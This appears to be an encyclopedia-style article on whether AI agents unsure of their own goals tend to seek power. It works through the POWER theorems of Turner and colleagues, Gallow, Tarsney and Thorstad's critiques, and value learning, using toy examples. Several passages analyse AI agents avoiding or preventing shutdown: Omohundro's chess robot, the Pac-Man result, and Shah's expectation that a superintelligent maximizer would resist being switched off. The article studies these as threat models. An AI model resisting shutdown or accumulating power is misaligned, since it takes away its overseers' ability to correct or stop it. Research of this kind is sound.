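# Power-seeking by agents that are unsure of their own goals

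## What it means for an agent to be unsure of its own goal

An agent is anything that pursues a goal by choosing among actions, such as a person, a company or a computer program. In research on AI safety, an agent seeks power when it acts to keep its options open, or to gain resources and control that would serve many different goals. Most of the literature deals with agents that have one definite goal, and it contains informal arguments and mathematical proofs that a great many such goals make power worth having. Far less of it deals with agents that have to act while unsure of their own goal. Such an agent might have less reason to seek power because it isn't fully committed to any one goal, or more reason because power would keep its options open until it learns what its goal is. It might also leave the decision to a human who knows the goal.

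The worry about power rests on an idea called instrumental convergence. An agent pursues a final goal for its own sake and an instrumental goal as a means to something else. In *The Basic AI Drives*, Omohundro (2007) proposed that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, guard their goals against change and acquire resources, unless their designers took steps to prevent it. Omohundro's *AGI-08 Talk* (2009) gives the example of a robot that cares only about playing chess. It has a reason to resist being switched off, because it could then play no more chess. In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) stated the idea as a thesis that some things raise the chances of success for a wide range of final goals in a wide range of situations, so many intelligent agents will probably pursue them. Bostrom's candidates were survival, stable final goals, better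 thinking, better technology and more resources. In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) points out that many if not all of these count as forms of power, because each increases what an agent can achieve.

### The basic vocabulary

Formal work usually models an agent's situation as a Markov decision process, which resembles a one-player board game. A state is a complete description of the situation at one step, like a position on the board. In each state the agent chooses among the available actions, and each action leads to a next state, either with certainty or with fixed probabilities. The next state depends only on the current state and action, not on how the agent got there. A policy is a rule that assigns an action to every state.

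A reward function represents an agent's goal formally. It gives each state a number, which the agent collects at every step it spends there. Later rewards usually count for less. For each step of delay, the agent multiplies a reward by the discount factor $\gamma$, a number between 0 and 1, so a reward of 1 that is two steps away counts for $\gamma^2$. An agent that will collect 1 at every step forever, starting now, values the whole stream at $1 + \gamma + \gamma^2 + \dots = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 2 if $\gamma$ is 0.5, 10 if it is 0.9 and 100 if it is 0.99. An agent with a discount factor near 1 is called patient.

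The value of a state under a policy is the discounted reward that the agent can expect if it starts there and follows that policy. The state's optimal value is the highest value that any policy achieves. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses these definitions in its theorems. Its measure of a state's power, written POWER, is essentially an average of the state's optimal values over many reward functions.

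Economists and philosophers more often speak of utility, a number that an agent assigns to a whole outcome or course of events. Discounted reward is one kind of utility. When an agent is unsure what an action will lead to, it can calculate the action's expected utility by multiplying the utility of each possible result by its probability and adding up the products. For example, an action with a 0.8 chance of a utility of 10 and a 0.2 chance of 0 has an expected utility of 8, so an agent that maximizes expected utility will prefer it to a certain 7.

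Omohundro argues that an agent would maximize expected utility by appealing to a theorem from economics, on which any agent that does otherwise is open to exploitation. Someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, spending time and energy without ever ending up better off by their own standards. But Bostrom notes that an agent with somewhat incoherent beliefs loses little if it never meets a bookmaker clever enough to exploit them, and Tarsney is skeptical that optimization must turn agents into maximizers of expected utility. Tarsney still adopts the assumption as an account of what it is to choose means well, and it has the advantage of leaving the agent's final goals completely open.

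### An agent with several candidate goals

An agent need not know its utility function from the start. *Learning What to Value* (Dewey, 2011) proposes a design for agents that don't, as an alternative to reinforcement learning, which defines an agent by the rewards it tries to maximize. Dewey argued that maximizing expected reward is not what people want, so the actions of a very intelligent reinforcement learner would often conflict with what they do want. The proposed agent is called a value learner. Its designers give it a pool of possible utility functions, a probability for each, and a rule for what counts as evidence about which one is right.

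Each function in the pool is a candidate goal, and the probability that the agent gives to its being the right one is the agent's credence in that goal. The credences move. joaolkf and RogerDearnaley, in *Value Learning*, an entry in the wiki of the online forum LessWrong, quote the passage in which Dewey makes the probability of each function depend on the interaction history, the record of everything the agent has observed and done. To evaluate an action, the agent runs through the histories that might follow from it. It scores each history by every utility function in the pool, weights each score by the credence that function would have *at the end of that history*, and then weights the result by how probable the history is given the action:

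$$EU(a) = \sum_h P(h \mid a) \sum_U P(U \mid h)\, U(h)$$

Here $a$ is the action, $h$ a possible history and $U$ a candidate goal. The term $P(U \mid h)$ is important because it is the credence the agent would have in $U$ after seeing $h$. *Value learners & wireheading* illustrates Dewey's rules with a drone that is bringing someone a sandwich and can fly either to their workplace or to their home. Suppose one candidate goal rewards a delivery at work and the other a delivery at home, and a phone call on the way would reveal which is right. In the histories that include the call, the drone ends with nearly all its credence on one goal. The drone already uses those later credences in its calculation before takeoff, so it takes into account what it expects to learn.

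Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online reference work, describes the same sort of agent with a different device, the meta-utility function. This is a fixed rule that assigns a utility function to each way the world might be. In the entry's example, eating cake is worth €8 to the agent if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and €10 if it was the other way around. An agent built like this has a reason to read up on political history, at least if it could get something worth €9 instead of the cake. (If cake wins either way, or loses either way, the answer changes nothing.)

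The example shows why ordinary probability theory applies. The agent's meta-utility function stays the same throughout, but the agent does not know a fact about the world. Arbital uses the term "ideal target" for the utility function the agent would arrive at after taking in all possible evidence.

Learning one's goal is therefore also different from changing it. Bostrom makes this distinction for people. He says that we often do not know precisely what our final goals are, and that we are glad to revise our beliefs about them as we get to know ourselves. Someone who decides to have a child, expecting to care about the child later in a way they do not now, is letting the goal itself change. Bostrom's instrumental reason for guarding one's goals is a reason to avoid changing them, but not to avoid finding out what they already were.

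### Uncertainty, plurality and indeterminacy

An agent can have several goals without being uncertain what its goal is. Omohundro imagines that the builders of the chess robot also want it to play checkers, so it has to weigh one game against the other. If the builders wanted only one of the games, and the robot could find out which by reading its order form, this is uncertainty, because there is a fact about the goal that evidence could reveal. If they wanted both, and wrote into the program that a win at chess counts twice as much as a win at checkers, this is plurality, because the robot has several goals with fixed weights and nothing to learn about what they are. If the builders never thought about the matter and nothing in the program settles it, the robot's goal is indeterminate until something supplies an answer.

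Williams (2016), in *Indeterminacy, Angst and Conflicting Values*, works out the last of these conditions for human choices. In one case, a person has a box of goods to give to either an arts charity or a charity for the homeless. Suppose the box would do 10 units of good for the arts or 8 for the homeless. To compare them, the person needs a weight $w$ for the arts and $1-w$ for the homeless. If $w$ is fixed at 0.4, the arts charity scores 4 and the homeless charity 4.8, so the person should give the box to the homeless charity. With the weight fixed, a person with these two values acts exactly like someone with a single compound goal.

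Now suppose that the only fact about $w$ is that it lies between 0.3 and 0.6. The arts charity wins whenever $w$ is above about 0.44, so some permissible weights favor it and others favor the other charity. This differs from a tie, which a small improvement to either option would break. For example, when someone has already picked a charity and is choosing between two equally good credit cards, an extra half a percent on one card decides the matter. But raising the good done for the arts from 10 to 10.5 only moves the threshold to about 0.43, which is still well inside the range, so the person is as torn as before.

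London and Mohseni (2025), in *Learning the Value of Value Learning*, discuss the philosopher Isaac Levi's earlier account of how an agent can be unsure how to weigh its values. It may not have the time to work out how they fit together, or there may be no unique trade-off between them. Levi advised such an agent to consider every weighting that is still open, discard the acts that these weightings rule out, and use further values to choose among the rest. Agents who follow this advice will sometimes make choices that fit no utility function, so an agent with an indeterminate goal need not maximize expected utility. Treating the open weightings as a set of credences wrongly assumes that there is a fact about which weighting is correct.

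Reflection can also make a vague value more exact, as well as settle how much weight a value gets. London and Mohseni describe an arborist and a baker who both claim the same rare orange and think that any gain for one is a loss for the other. On reflection, the arborist turns out to want the seeds and the baker the rind.

The distinction between uncertainty and plurality is less sharp than the definitions suggest. Arbital gives an example in which the agent's goal depends on a fair quantum coin that someone tossed inside a sealed box and then destroyed with explosives. Heads makes $U_1$ the right utility function and tails makes it $U_2$. The coin did land one way, but if the agent sees no way of ever discovering which, it will act as though it were certain that its goal was $0.5\,U_1 + 0.5\,U_2$. An agent that cares equally about both has the same utility function. Credences that no evidence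 can shift therefore affect behavior in the same way as fixed weights, and no one could tell from the agent's behavior which it had. So uncertainty about a goal makes a practical difference only where some observation might reduce it.

### Whose uncertainty?

Probabilities over goals appear throughout the literature on power-seeking, but they mostly represent the uncertainty of someone other than the agent. Turner and colleagues introduce their distribution over reward functions as "our prior beliefs about the agent's reward function". Tarsney uses randomly generated utility functions to represent our ignorance of what an agent ultimately wants. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow asks what to expect of a superintelligent agent called Sia when we know nothing about its desires. All three are concerned with what an observer should predict about the agent.

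Suppose a factory ships 300 robots, 100 with each of three goals, and every robot knows its own goal. An onlooker who sees one of them leave the factory should have a credence of one third in each goal. The onlooker can predict what the robot will do by working out what each type would choose and counting how many types would choose each action. A single robot that has a credence of one third in each goal must instead combine the three goals and then choose one action, which may be an action that few or none of the 300 robots would have chosen.

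### A choice between an outcome and a hub

A very small environment can make the problem exact. It has three outcomes, A, B and C, and an agent that enters one stays there permanently. From the start, the agent can either enter A directly or go to a hub, from which it can enter A, B or C at the next step. There are three candidate goals, one for each outcome. Each goal gives a reward of 1 for every step spent in its outcome and 0 for every step elsewhere, including the start and the hub. Because all three give rewards at the same rate, the example does not address the problem of putting rival goals on one scale.

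The hub is a simple model of power because an agent that moves there can still reach A, B or C, though reaching A this way takes an extra step. An agent that is sure of its goal can choose by comparing the discounted reward from each route. With a discount factor of 0.9, an agent that wants A gets $\gamma/(1-\gamma) = 9$ by entering it directly and $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma) = 8.1$ by going through the hub, so it enters A directly. An agent that wants B or C gets 8.1 through the hub and nothing otherwise.

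Suppose a single agent assigns a probability to each of the three goals being its own and maximizes expected utility. It may or may not expect to learn more about its goal before it has to leave the hub. Does it choose the hub?

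## What the power-seeking theorems prove, and about whom

The best-known theorems about power-seeking are about agents that know their own goals. They count how many of those agents would do best by keeping their options open. In the hub example, the agent that wants A goes straight to A, and the agents that want B and C go through the hub, so two of the three agents do best by going through the hub. Turner and colleagues proved that such counts favor keeping options open in a broad class of environments, whatever reward function one starts from.

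### Describing options without mentioning goals

To compare what an agent can do in different states, Turner and colleagues describe each policy by the visits it produces. Suppose an agent starts in some state and follows a policy forever. Count its visits to every state, multiplying each visit by $\gamma$ for every step of delay. The resulting list of numbers is the policy's visit distribution. The hub example has four of them when $\gamma$ is 0.9:

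| Course of action | Start | Hub | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter A directly | 1 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub, then A | 1 | 0.9 | 8.1 | 0 | 0 |
| Hub, then B | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 8.1 | 0 |
| Hub, then C | 1 | 0.9 | 0 | 0 | 8.1 |

Every row adds up to 10, because the agent is in some state at each step and the discounted number of steps is $1/(1-\gamma)$. A row's value for a particular agent is the sum of each entry times that agent's reward for the state. The table contains no rewards, so it describes what an agent can do regardless of what it wants.

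A visit distribution doesn't affect the argument if it is never strictly better than all the alternatives. For example, if an agent can stay in either of two neighboring states, it never does strictly better by alternating between them, because it could stay in whichever gives more reward.

### Swapping rewards and counting the results

An agent stands in a corridor with a door at each end. The left door leads to a room L, which has no way out. The right door leads to a room R, where the agent can either stay forever or move on to a further room S and stay there. Going right therefore gives the agent an option that matches staying in L, which is staying in R, and also the option of S. Turner and colleagues say in such a case that the set of options on the right contains a copy of the set on the left. More exactly, there must be a relabeling that swaps pairs of states, leaves the rest alone,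 and turns every visit distribution in the smaller set into one in the larger set.

Suppose a reward function makes the left door strictly better, such as 5 for L, 3 for R and 1 for S. If we swap the rewards of L and R, staying in R gives a reward of 5 and staying in L gives 3, so the right door is strictly better. The same swap works for every reward function that favors the left door, and it never turns two different reward functions into the same one. Each of them therefore has its own partner that favors the right door, so the right door's count is always at least as high as the left door's.

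A permutation of a reward function reassigns the same rewards among the states, and the function's orbit is the set of all its permutations. Turner and colleagues say that going right is better for "most" reward functions if, in every orbit, at least as many permutations strictly favor going right as strictly favor going left. With rewards of 5, 3 and 1 and a discount factor of 0.9, four of the six permutations favor going right and two favor going left. An even split would also meet the definition. *The Veto Variable* (2026) makes the related point that the result is about most reward functions under assumptions of symmetry, not all of them.

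The count can go the other way when the symmetry fails. In the hub example, the detour takes an extra step, so the hub's rows contain 8.1 where the row for entering A directly contains 9. No relabeling can turn that row into one of the hub's. Suppose the three outcomes give rewards of 10, 9.5 and 0 in some order. An agent that gets 10 from B and 9.5 from A would collect 81 by going through the hub but 85.5 by entering A directly. Of the six ways to assign these rewards to the outcomes, four favor entering A directly. With any discount factor above 0.95, the detour loses less than the difference between 10 and 9.5, and four of the six favor the hub.

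Turner and colleagues prove a separate theorem for agents so patient that they care only about their average reward per step. That average depends on where the agent ends up, not on how long it takes to get there. The theorem implies that these agents tend to end up in the larger of two similar sets of final destinations. In the hub example, B and C form a larger set than A alone, and an agent can reach B or C only through the hub.

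This theorem also implies the result about shutdown. Designers often represent shutdown as a state that the agent can never leave. If the agent could instead settle in any of several other states, then avoiding shutdown maximizes average reward under most reward functions. In the video game Pac-Man, most reward functions make it optimal to avoid a nearby ghost, even though few of them resemble the game's own scoring. The theorem covers only where an agent stays, so it doesn't rule out temporary stops, such as a robot pausing in the middle of a room on its way to something else.

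### How POWER is calculated

The measure that Turner and colleagues call POWER captures how well an agent can pursue a range of goals from a given state. For a state $s$, a discount factor $\gamma$ and a probability distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions, they define it as

$$\text{POWER}_{\mathcal{D}}(s,\gamma) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\; \mathbb{E}_{R\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[V^*_R(s,\gamma) - R(s)\big]$$

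Here $V^*_R(s,\gamma)$ is the optimal value of state $s$ under the reward function $R$, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over reward functions drawn from $\mathcal{D}$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for the current step, because the agent gets that reward whatever it does. The fraction in front converts a discounted total into an amount per step. Without it, the result would grow without limit as $\gamma$ approached 1.

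For example, suppose the reward of each state is an independent random draw, with every number between 0 and 1 equally likely. An agent in a shutdown state gets the same draw forever, so that state's POWER is the average of one draw, 1/2. If the agent can stay where it is or move permanently to a neighboring state, it gets the better of two draws, which averages 2/3. The POWER of the hub is 3/4, the average of the best of three draws.

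POWER also reflects how freely an agent can use its options. In one of the paper's examples, an agent can visit a neighboring state but cannot stay there, so it can collect a high reward there only every other step. The POWER of its position is 2/3 if the agent is extremely impatient but falls toward 7/12 as it becomes more patient.

An action seeks more POWER than another if it leads, on average, to states with more POWER. This ranking depends on the distribution $\mathcal{D}$ over reward functions. If $\mathcal{D}$ contains only a reward function that rewards shutdown, then shutdown has the highest POWER. Turner and colleagues therefore permute the distribution, as they do a single reward function. They prove that a state whose options contain a copy of another state's options has at least as much POWER as the other state under most permutations of any distribution with bounded rewards.

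The definition of POWER does not guarantee that optimal agents seek it. Turner and colleagues give an example in which one action leads to a state with a POWER of 3/4 and another to a state with a POWER of 2/3. The state with more POWER gives access to one more outcome, but it is a detour for an agent that wants either of the other two. The action that leads to less POWER is therefore optimal with probability 2/3. This can happen because POWER averages how much agents can get, whereas the probability that an action is optimal depends only on how often it is the best one, not on how much better it is.

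### Agents that are not optimal

Trained systems rarely follow optimal policies, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) showed that the argument needs a retargetable way of choosing, not an optimal policy. A way of choosing is retargetable if someone could redirect it by changing a parameter, such as a utility function.

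"Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power" uses as its main example a simplified Pac-Man with three final outcomes, which are death by ghost, a cherry and an apple. Suppose the agent's utilities for these are 10, 5 and 0 in some order. Death is the best outcome in two of the six possible orders, and one of the fruits is best in the other four. The theorem doesn't require the agent to maximize anything, however. Suppose the agent instead reads a whole number from 1 to 6 and goes to the ghost only if the number is 1. Changing the 1 to any other number redirects it to a fruit, so five of the six settings keep it alive. An agent that goes to the ghost whatever number it reads isn't retargetable, so the theorem doesn't apply to it.

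Turner and Tadepalli also quantify the tendency. Suppose $n$ permutations each redirect the agent from a set of outcomes X to a set Y, and the redirected settings never coincide. Then in every orbit, at least $n$ times as many settings lead to Y as to X. For Pac-Man's utilities, $n$ is 2. If staying alive gave access to a thousand outcomes as easy to reach as the ghost, $n$ would be 1,000.

Whether a training method is retargetable depends partly on how capable it is. Turner and Tadepalli discuss the video game Montezuma's Revenge. An early deep-learning algorithm called DQN never learned to leave the game's first room, so changing the rewards outside that room could not affect what it did. A better explorer might stay in the first room because its reward for the key there is higher than its reward for a sword elsewhere. Swapping the two rewards would send it out to get the sword. Turner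 and Tadepalli speculate that more impressive algorithms will usually be more retargetable, and that training will therefore produce more agents that seek power.

Turner's post announcing the paper *Parametrically retargetable decision-makers tend to seek power*, which has the same title, lists other agents that the theorems cover, including agents that minimize expected utility and agents that settle for any plan that is good enough. A commenter on the post found that the definition of "most" doesn't always let us rank options by which is better under most settings of a parameter. Suppose that under three settings, the first option scores 1, 2 and 3, the second scores 3, 1 and 2, and the third scores 2, 3 and 1. The first option then beats the second under two of the three settings, the second beats the third under two, and the third beats the first under two. The same kind of cycle can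 arise when a committee votes on three proposals. The commenter later noted that such cycles can't occur if each option is recorded only as optimal or not optimal.

### From permutations to predictions

Counting permutations shows how other agents would behave if they had the same rewards assigned to different states. Thorstad (2026) argues in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* that such facts are "motivationally inert". Thorstad considers an agent that can shut itself down or enter one of two rooms. It values being shut down at 3, two states in the left room at 2 each, two states in the right room at 1 each, and everything else at 0. Many permutations of these values would send the agent into one of the rooms, but it will shut itself down because it maximizes the values it has.

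The count might still help predict what kind of agent developers are likely to build. If an agent that accepts shutdown could easily have ended up with a permutation of its values, then developers who train many such agents should expect a lot of them to resist shutdown. Thorstad thinks this is the most natural way to understand the concern, but doubts that the permuted values could easily have come about. A person might value helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. It doesn't follow that this person could easily have had the two values the other way round. If we add blackmail at −150 and murder at −500, most permutations of the four values favor a crime, but having more crimes to choose from hardly makes the person more likely to have turned out a criminal.

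Turner and colleagues concede part of this. Their count gives every permutation the same weight, they note, although designers are more likely to specify some than others and usually try to specify a good one. They add that it may be hard to find the permutations that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. The disagreement is therefore about training, which the 2021 model does not include. Thorstad is right that the theorem alone gives no probability that a particular agent will seek power. But Thorstad also expects a superintelligent agent to learn reliably that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. This is an empirical claim, and the theorem provides no evidence for or against it.

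The count also depends on how one divides the world into states. Thorstad imagines replacing the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of harmless states in which the agent does things like counting sheep. The agent can move freely within Dreamland but can never leave. If Dreamland is big enough, its options contain a copy of those in either room, and the theorem implies that most reward functions favor going there. If real agents would behave this way, developers could deal with the danger by telling them about Dreamland. If real agents would instead see little difference between one way of counting sheep and another, then the number of states was never a good way to predict their behavior. A defender of the count could reply that it should include only states that differ in ways agents care about. That is reasonable, but it requires knowing something about the agents' goals,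 and the count was appealing because it seemed not to require this.

Even if most agents seek power, they may not seek much of it. Thorstad distinguishes three claims: that power would help agents reach their goals, that agents will pursue it, and that they will pursue it so far that humanity permanently loses control. Only the last supports the prediction of a catastrophe. Thorstad also notes that an agent with several goals won't always sacrifice the others for one of them. Turner and colleagues conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but they present this as an extrapolation, not a theorem.

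### How much convergence remains

In *Instrumental Convergence?*, Gallow assigns explicit probabilities to goals instead of counting permutations. Gallow imagines a superintelligent agent, Sia, whose desires are chosen at random. Each complete course the world could take has a value, a number representing how well it would satisfy Sia. An observer expects the same average value for every course, thinks values above and below this average are equally likely, and learns nothing about one course's value from another's. Gallow proves that in any single decision, Sia is equally likely to prefer either of two actions, however different their consequences are.

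Some biases appear once Sia has more than two options or faces a series of choices. Sia is more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, at least if the random desires follow a bell curve. The expected utility of an action with many possible results is an average of many random values, so it is seldom extreme enough to be the highest. In Gallow's illustration with three actions, Sia's chances of choosing them are about 38%, 33% and 29%. Sia is also more likely to choose actions that lead to further choices and, in many simple cases, more likely to keep its present desires. Gallow doesn't find a general bias toward survival, resources or better technology.

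The hub example shows how these findings fit with those of Turner and colleagues. Suppose Sia can care about the route as well as the destination, so that the four plans lead to four different histories, with values drawn independently from the same distribution. Entering A directly has an even chance of being better than any single plan that goes through the hub. But it is the best of all four plans only a quarter of the time, so Sia goes to the hub with probability 3/4.

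A commenter on Gallow's draft objected that it doesn't model actions that put Sia in a better position for later, such as developing technology. Gallow replied that there is a bias toward actions that open up choices, because more plans begin with them, but also a bias against plans that leave more to chance, as these may. Gallow didn't know which bias would be stronger. The commenter then suggested a world with no chance in it and the same number of actions either way, where an early improvement in technology makes every later change to the world ten times as large. Almost all of the best plans could begin with the improvement, even though any two complete plans remain equally likely to be preferred. The commenter seems right that even odds between complete plans don't imply even odds between first steps, which are mostly what matter for whether agents seek power.

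An option that leads to more choices can still be dangerous. Gallow imagines offering Sia a choice between a safe option that ends the game and a round of Russian roulette. If Sia survives, it gets the same choice again. More plans begin with roulette than with the safe option, so if Sia settles on a complete plan in advance, it is much more likely to pull the trigger. Counting later choices therefore predicts self-preservation in some situations and recklessness in others.

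Tarsney drops the assumption that agents collect rewards step by step and works with decision trees, which end in a final outcome. An agent's power at a point in the tree is the range of lotteries that it can bring about from there. A lottery is a set of probabilities for the possible outcomes, such as a 70% chance of A and a 30% chance of B. Tarsney then considers an agent with a randomly generated utility function. The distribution behind it must treat all outcomes alike, must not rule out any region of possible utilities, and must give zero probability to an agent that doesn't care which outcome it gets. Tarsney proves results for four ways of making "a wider range" precise:

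| X gives more power than Y if | A random agent is |
|---|---|
| X allows every lottery that Y allows, and others too | more likely to choose X |
| X allows every lottery that Y allows, and also small changes to each in every direction | certain, with probability 1, to choose X |
| X allows more than Y after a relabeling of the outcomes | at least as likely to choose X |
| X allows more than Y in every direction after a relabeling of the outcomes | more likely to choose X |

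The hub is an example of the first row if one ignores any loss from delay. An agent at the hub can bring about any of the three outcomes, or any mixture of them, while an agent that enters A gets only A. Agents that like B or C best will go to the hub. Those that like A best are indifferent between entering A and going to the hub, and Tarsney assumes that they choose at random. If every agent has a single favorite, five in six go to the hub.

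Gallow had warned that some definitions of power make its usefulness trivial. If power means being able to pursue your ends without giving anything up, then it is useful in the same trivial way that free birthday candles are. Tarsney grants that the first two results are elementary, but points out that they imply agents will give something up to gain power. If X gives more power than Y in every direction, then any agent with preferences will accept at least a small risk of an outcome it dislikes in order to get X. Having power in this sense also need not leave anyone else with less. In Tarsney's example, friends are ordering a pizza, and each would go along with whatever toppings another suggested, so each has complete power over the order.

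Real choices usually open some possibilities and close others, in which case the options may have no ranking by power. Tarsney proves that this problem is unavoidable. Suppose there are three outcomes. One option lets an agent rule out any one of them and face even odds between the other two. The other option lets it raise the probability of any one outcome to 3/5, with 1/5 for each of the rest. An agent that is easy to please, with utilities of 1, 1 and 0, gets 1 from ruling out the bad outcome and only 4/5 from the other option. An agent that is hard to please, with utilities of 1, 0 and 0, gets 1/2 from ruling out a bad outcome and 3/5 from making the good one more likely. Unless we know which kind of agent is more common, we can't say which option a random agent is likely to choose. So no complete ranking of options by power can predict agents' choices when we know so little about their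 goals.

The exception is an agent that has a good chance of near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Nearly every agent that maximizes expected utility would find such a chance attractive, whatever its goals, unless it already expected to do very well or would have to give up too much in the attempt. Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence predicts more about future AI systems if some of them will have such opportunities, and less if they will live among many other powerful agents, as people do now. He doesn't argue that the goals of real AI systems will be random or nearly random.

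### Whose probabilities?

All of these results describe what different agents would do if each knew its own goal. Turner and colleagues use a distribution over reward functions to represent an observer's beliefs. They note that the results also hold if the observer knows exactly which reward function the agent has. Thorstad instead describes the model by writing that "agents have some credences c over possible reward functions", which makes the probabilities in the formula for POWER the agent's own. This change doesn't affect the mathematics of the theorems, and Thorstad's criticisms don't depend on it. But the conclusions would then be about an agent that is unsure of its own goal, and the theorems do not establish how such an agent behaves.

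This is because the formula for POWER first takes the optimal value for each reward function, assuming the policy that is best for that function, and then averages the results. This makes sense for a group of robots that each know what they want. If the goals A, B and C are equally common, the POWER of the hub is 1, because each robot goes from there to its own favorite outcome. A single agent with a credence of one third in each goal can't count on this value unless it will learn its goal before it leaves the hub. Otherwise it has to choose based on the average of the three goals.

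Such an agent would also have a credence of two thirds that the hub is the optimal first move. But an agent that maximizes expected utility can't just choose the action most likely to be optimal, because the size of the possible gains and losses also matters. A person who is 90% sure it won't rain may still take an umbrella. So although two of the three robots go to the hub, a robot that might be any of the three could still go elsewhere.

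## The view that averaging weakens the pull toward power

A robot that has a credence of one third in each of the goals A, B and C, and expects to learn nothing more about which is its own, enters A directly. This is worth 9 if A is its goal and nothing otherwise, so its expected value is 3. Any plan through the hub also ends in a single outcome, but one step later, so its expected value is at most 8.1/3, or 2.7. Going to the hub doesn't help the robot, because it will know no more there than it did at the start.

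On one view, uncertainty about goals weakens an agent's pull toward power. *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty* describes agents trained in simple environments to spread their credence over several ethical theories, and reports that this uncertainty can help curb the extreme behavior that comes from commitment to one theory. How far this finding applies to power-seeking depends on what happens to a set of goals when an agent averages them.

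### Why the agent acts on the average goal

Write $d_\pi(s)$ for the entry for state $s$ in the visit distribution of policy $\pi$. The policy's value under a candidate goal $R_i$ is the sum over all states of $d_\pi(s)$ times $R_i(s)$. If the agent's credence in $R_i$ is $p_i$, its expected value for the policy is

$$\sum_i p_i \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,R_i(s) \;=\; \sum_s d_\pi(s) \sum_i p_i\,R_i(s) \;=\; \sum_s d_\pi(s)\,\bar R(s)$$

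The first step only changes the order of addition. The second defines $\bar R$ as the mean reward function, the credence-weighted average of the candidates. The right-hand side is the value of the same policy for an agent certain that its goal is $\bar R$. Since this holds for every policy, the two agents rank all policies identically and do the same things.

Ramachandran and Amir, in *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, proved this for environments with finitely many states. They studied a machine that watches an expert to try to infer the expert's reward function. Many reward functions usually fit what the expert does, so the machine assigns each a probability, and the theorem lets it plan for the average instead of searching for a policy that does well across all of them. Schwarzer, Schneider and colleagues (2025), in *Supervised Reward Inference*, extended the proof to infinite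 sets of states. They require every reward function to be bounded, and either a discount factor below 1 or rewards that stop after a fixed number of steps. Some such condition is necessary because the average can otherwise be infinite. For example, if an agent has credences of 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on in goals that give an outcome rewards of 2, 4, 8 and so on, each goal adds 1 to the average.

The proof also assumes that $d_\pi$ is the same whichever candidate is right, which holds because the agent has no prospect of learning its goal. If it were going to learn its goal at the hub, it could go to A under one candidate and to B under another, and no single visit distribution would describe its plan.

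An example in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016) shows how much the average goal can differ from the candidates. A robot makes office supplies for a person who gives paperclips a weight of $\theta$ and staples a weight of $1-\theta$. It can make 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each. A robot that knew $\theta$ would make only one product unless $\theta$ lay between 4/9 and 5/9. If every value from 0 to 1 is equally likely, the chance that it would specialize is therefore 8/9. A robot that doesn't know $\theta$ and can't get more evidence before acting behaves as though $\theta$ were 1/2. Specializing is then worth 45 and the mixture 50, so it makes 50 of each. If it had first watched the person make two staples, and knew that the person does this only when $\theta$ is below 1/3, it would behave as though $\theta$ were 1/6 and make 90 staples.

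In *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a post on the AI Alignment Forum, michaelcohen argues that an agent might be conservative because it expects to learn more about its goal, not just because it is unsure of that goal. On this view, the intuition that an unsure agent would be careful is slightly off.

The experiments in *Inverse Reward Design* (2017) show the difference between averaging and caution. A robot has to cross terrain that includes lava, which its designer forgot to penalize. The robot treats the designer's reward function as evidence about what the designer wanted, so it gives some credence to goals on which lava is bad. But as the paper points out, maximizing expected reward would have made no use of that uncertainty. Suppose one candidate goal gives an unfamiliar terrain a reward of 3, another gives it −2, and both give dirt 0.1. With equal credences, the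 unfamiliar terrain averages 0.5, so the robot drives onto it. The experimenters instead had the robot choose the path that did best under the worst of its candidate goals, and it avoided the lava. Such a robot would also avoid unfamiliar things that were good, such as a pot of gold. And if its designers set the value of its starting position to zero under every candidate, it would tend to stay there whenever the candidates disagreed strongly. This may well be a good way to build a robot, but it adds an aversion to risk that an agent doesn't get just by being unsure of its goal and maximizing expected utility.

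### What the average goal inherits

The mean reward function is itself a reward function, so the theorems of Turner and colleagues apply to it. If we permute a distribution by changing which states get which rewards in the same way under every candidate, its mean undergoes the same permutation. So in environments with the symmetries the theorems need, most permutations of an uncertain agent's beliefs about its goal favor keeping options open, in the same sense of "most" as before.

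In the hub example, one can permute the agent's beliefs by permuting its credences. Each goal rewards one outcome, so the mean reward for an outcome equals the agent's credence in its goal. Credences of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 can be assigned to A, B and C in six ways, which gives six possible agents. With a discount factor of 0.9, the two agents with a credence of 0.5 in A enter A directly, and the other four go through the hub. The credences correspond to the parameter in Turner and Tadepalli's account of retargetable agents.

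However, the agent goes to the hub only if its credences differ by enough to make up for the delay. Going through the hub multiplies the reward from an outcome by 0.9, so the agent's credence in B or in C must be more than 1/0.9, or about 1.11, times its credence in A. With credences of 0.35, 0.33 and 0.32, no arrangement meets this condition, and all six agents enter A directly. If the discount factor were 0.95 instead, four of the six would go to the hub again. So in this example, near-equal credences remove the pull toward the hub only if the agent discounts delayed rewards steeply enough.

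In a comment on michaelcohen's post, the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah considers a superintelligent system that maximizes expected utility over a well-chosen set of candidate goals. He expects the system to prevent people from shutting it down, despite its uncertainty about which goal is right. He thinks this would be fine if the set contained the right goal and the system interpreted evidence correctly, but he sees no easy way to guarantee either.

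### How averaging weakens the pull

The clearest exception is a flat mean, which gives every state the same reward. If that reward is 0.5 and the discount factor is 0.9, every policy is worth 5, including one that leads straight to shutdown. Turner, Saxena and Tadepalli (2022) note in *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* that the mean is flat whenever each state's reward is drawn independently from the same distribution, which is a natural way to represent an agent that has no idea what it wants. Permuting a flat goal leaves it unchanged, and it strictly favors no option, so the theorems' condition for "most" holds only because the number of permutations favoring each option is zero.

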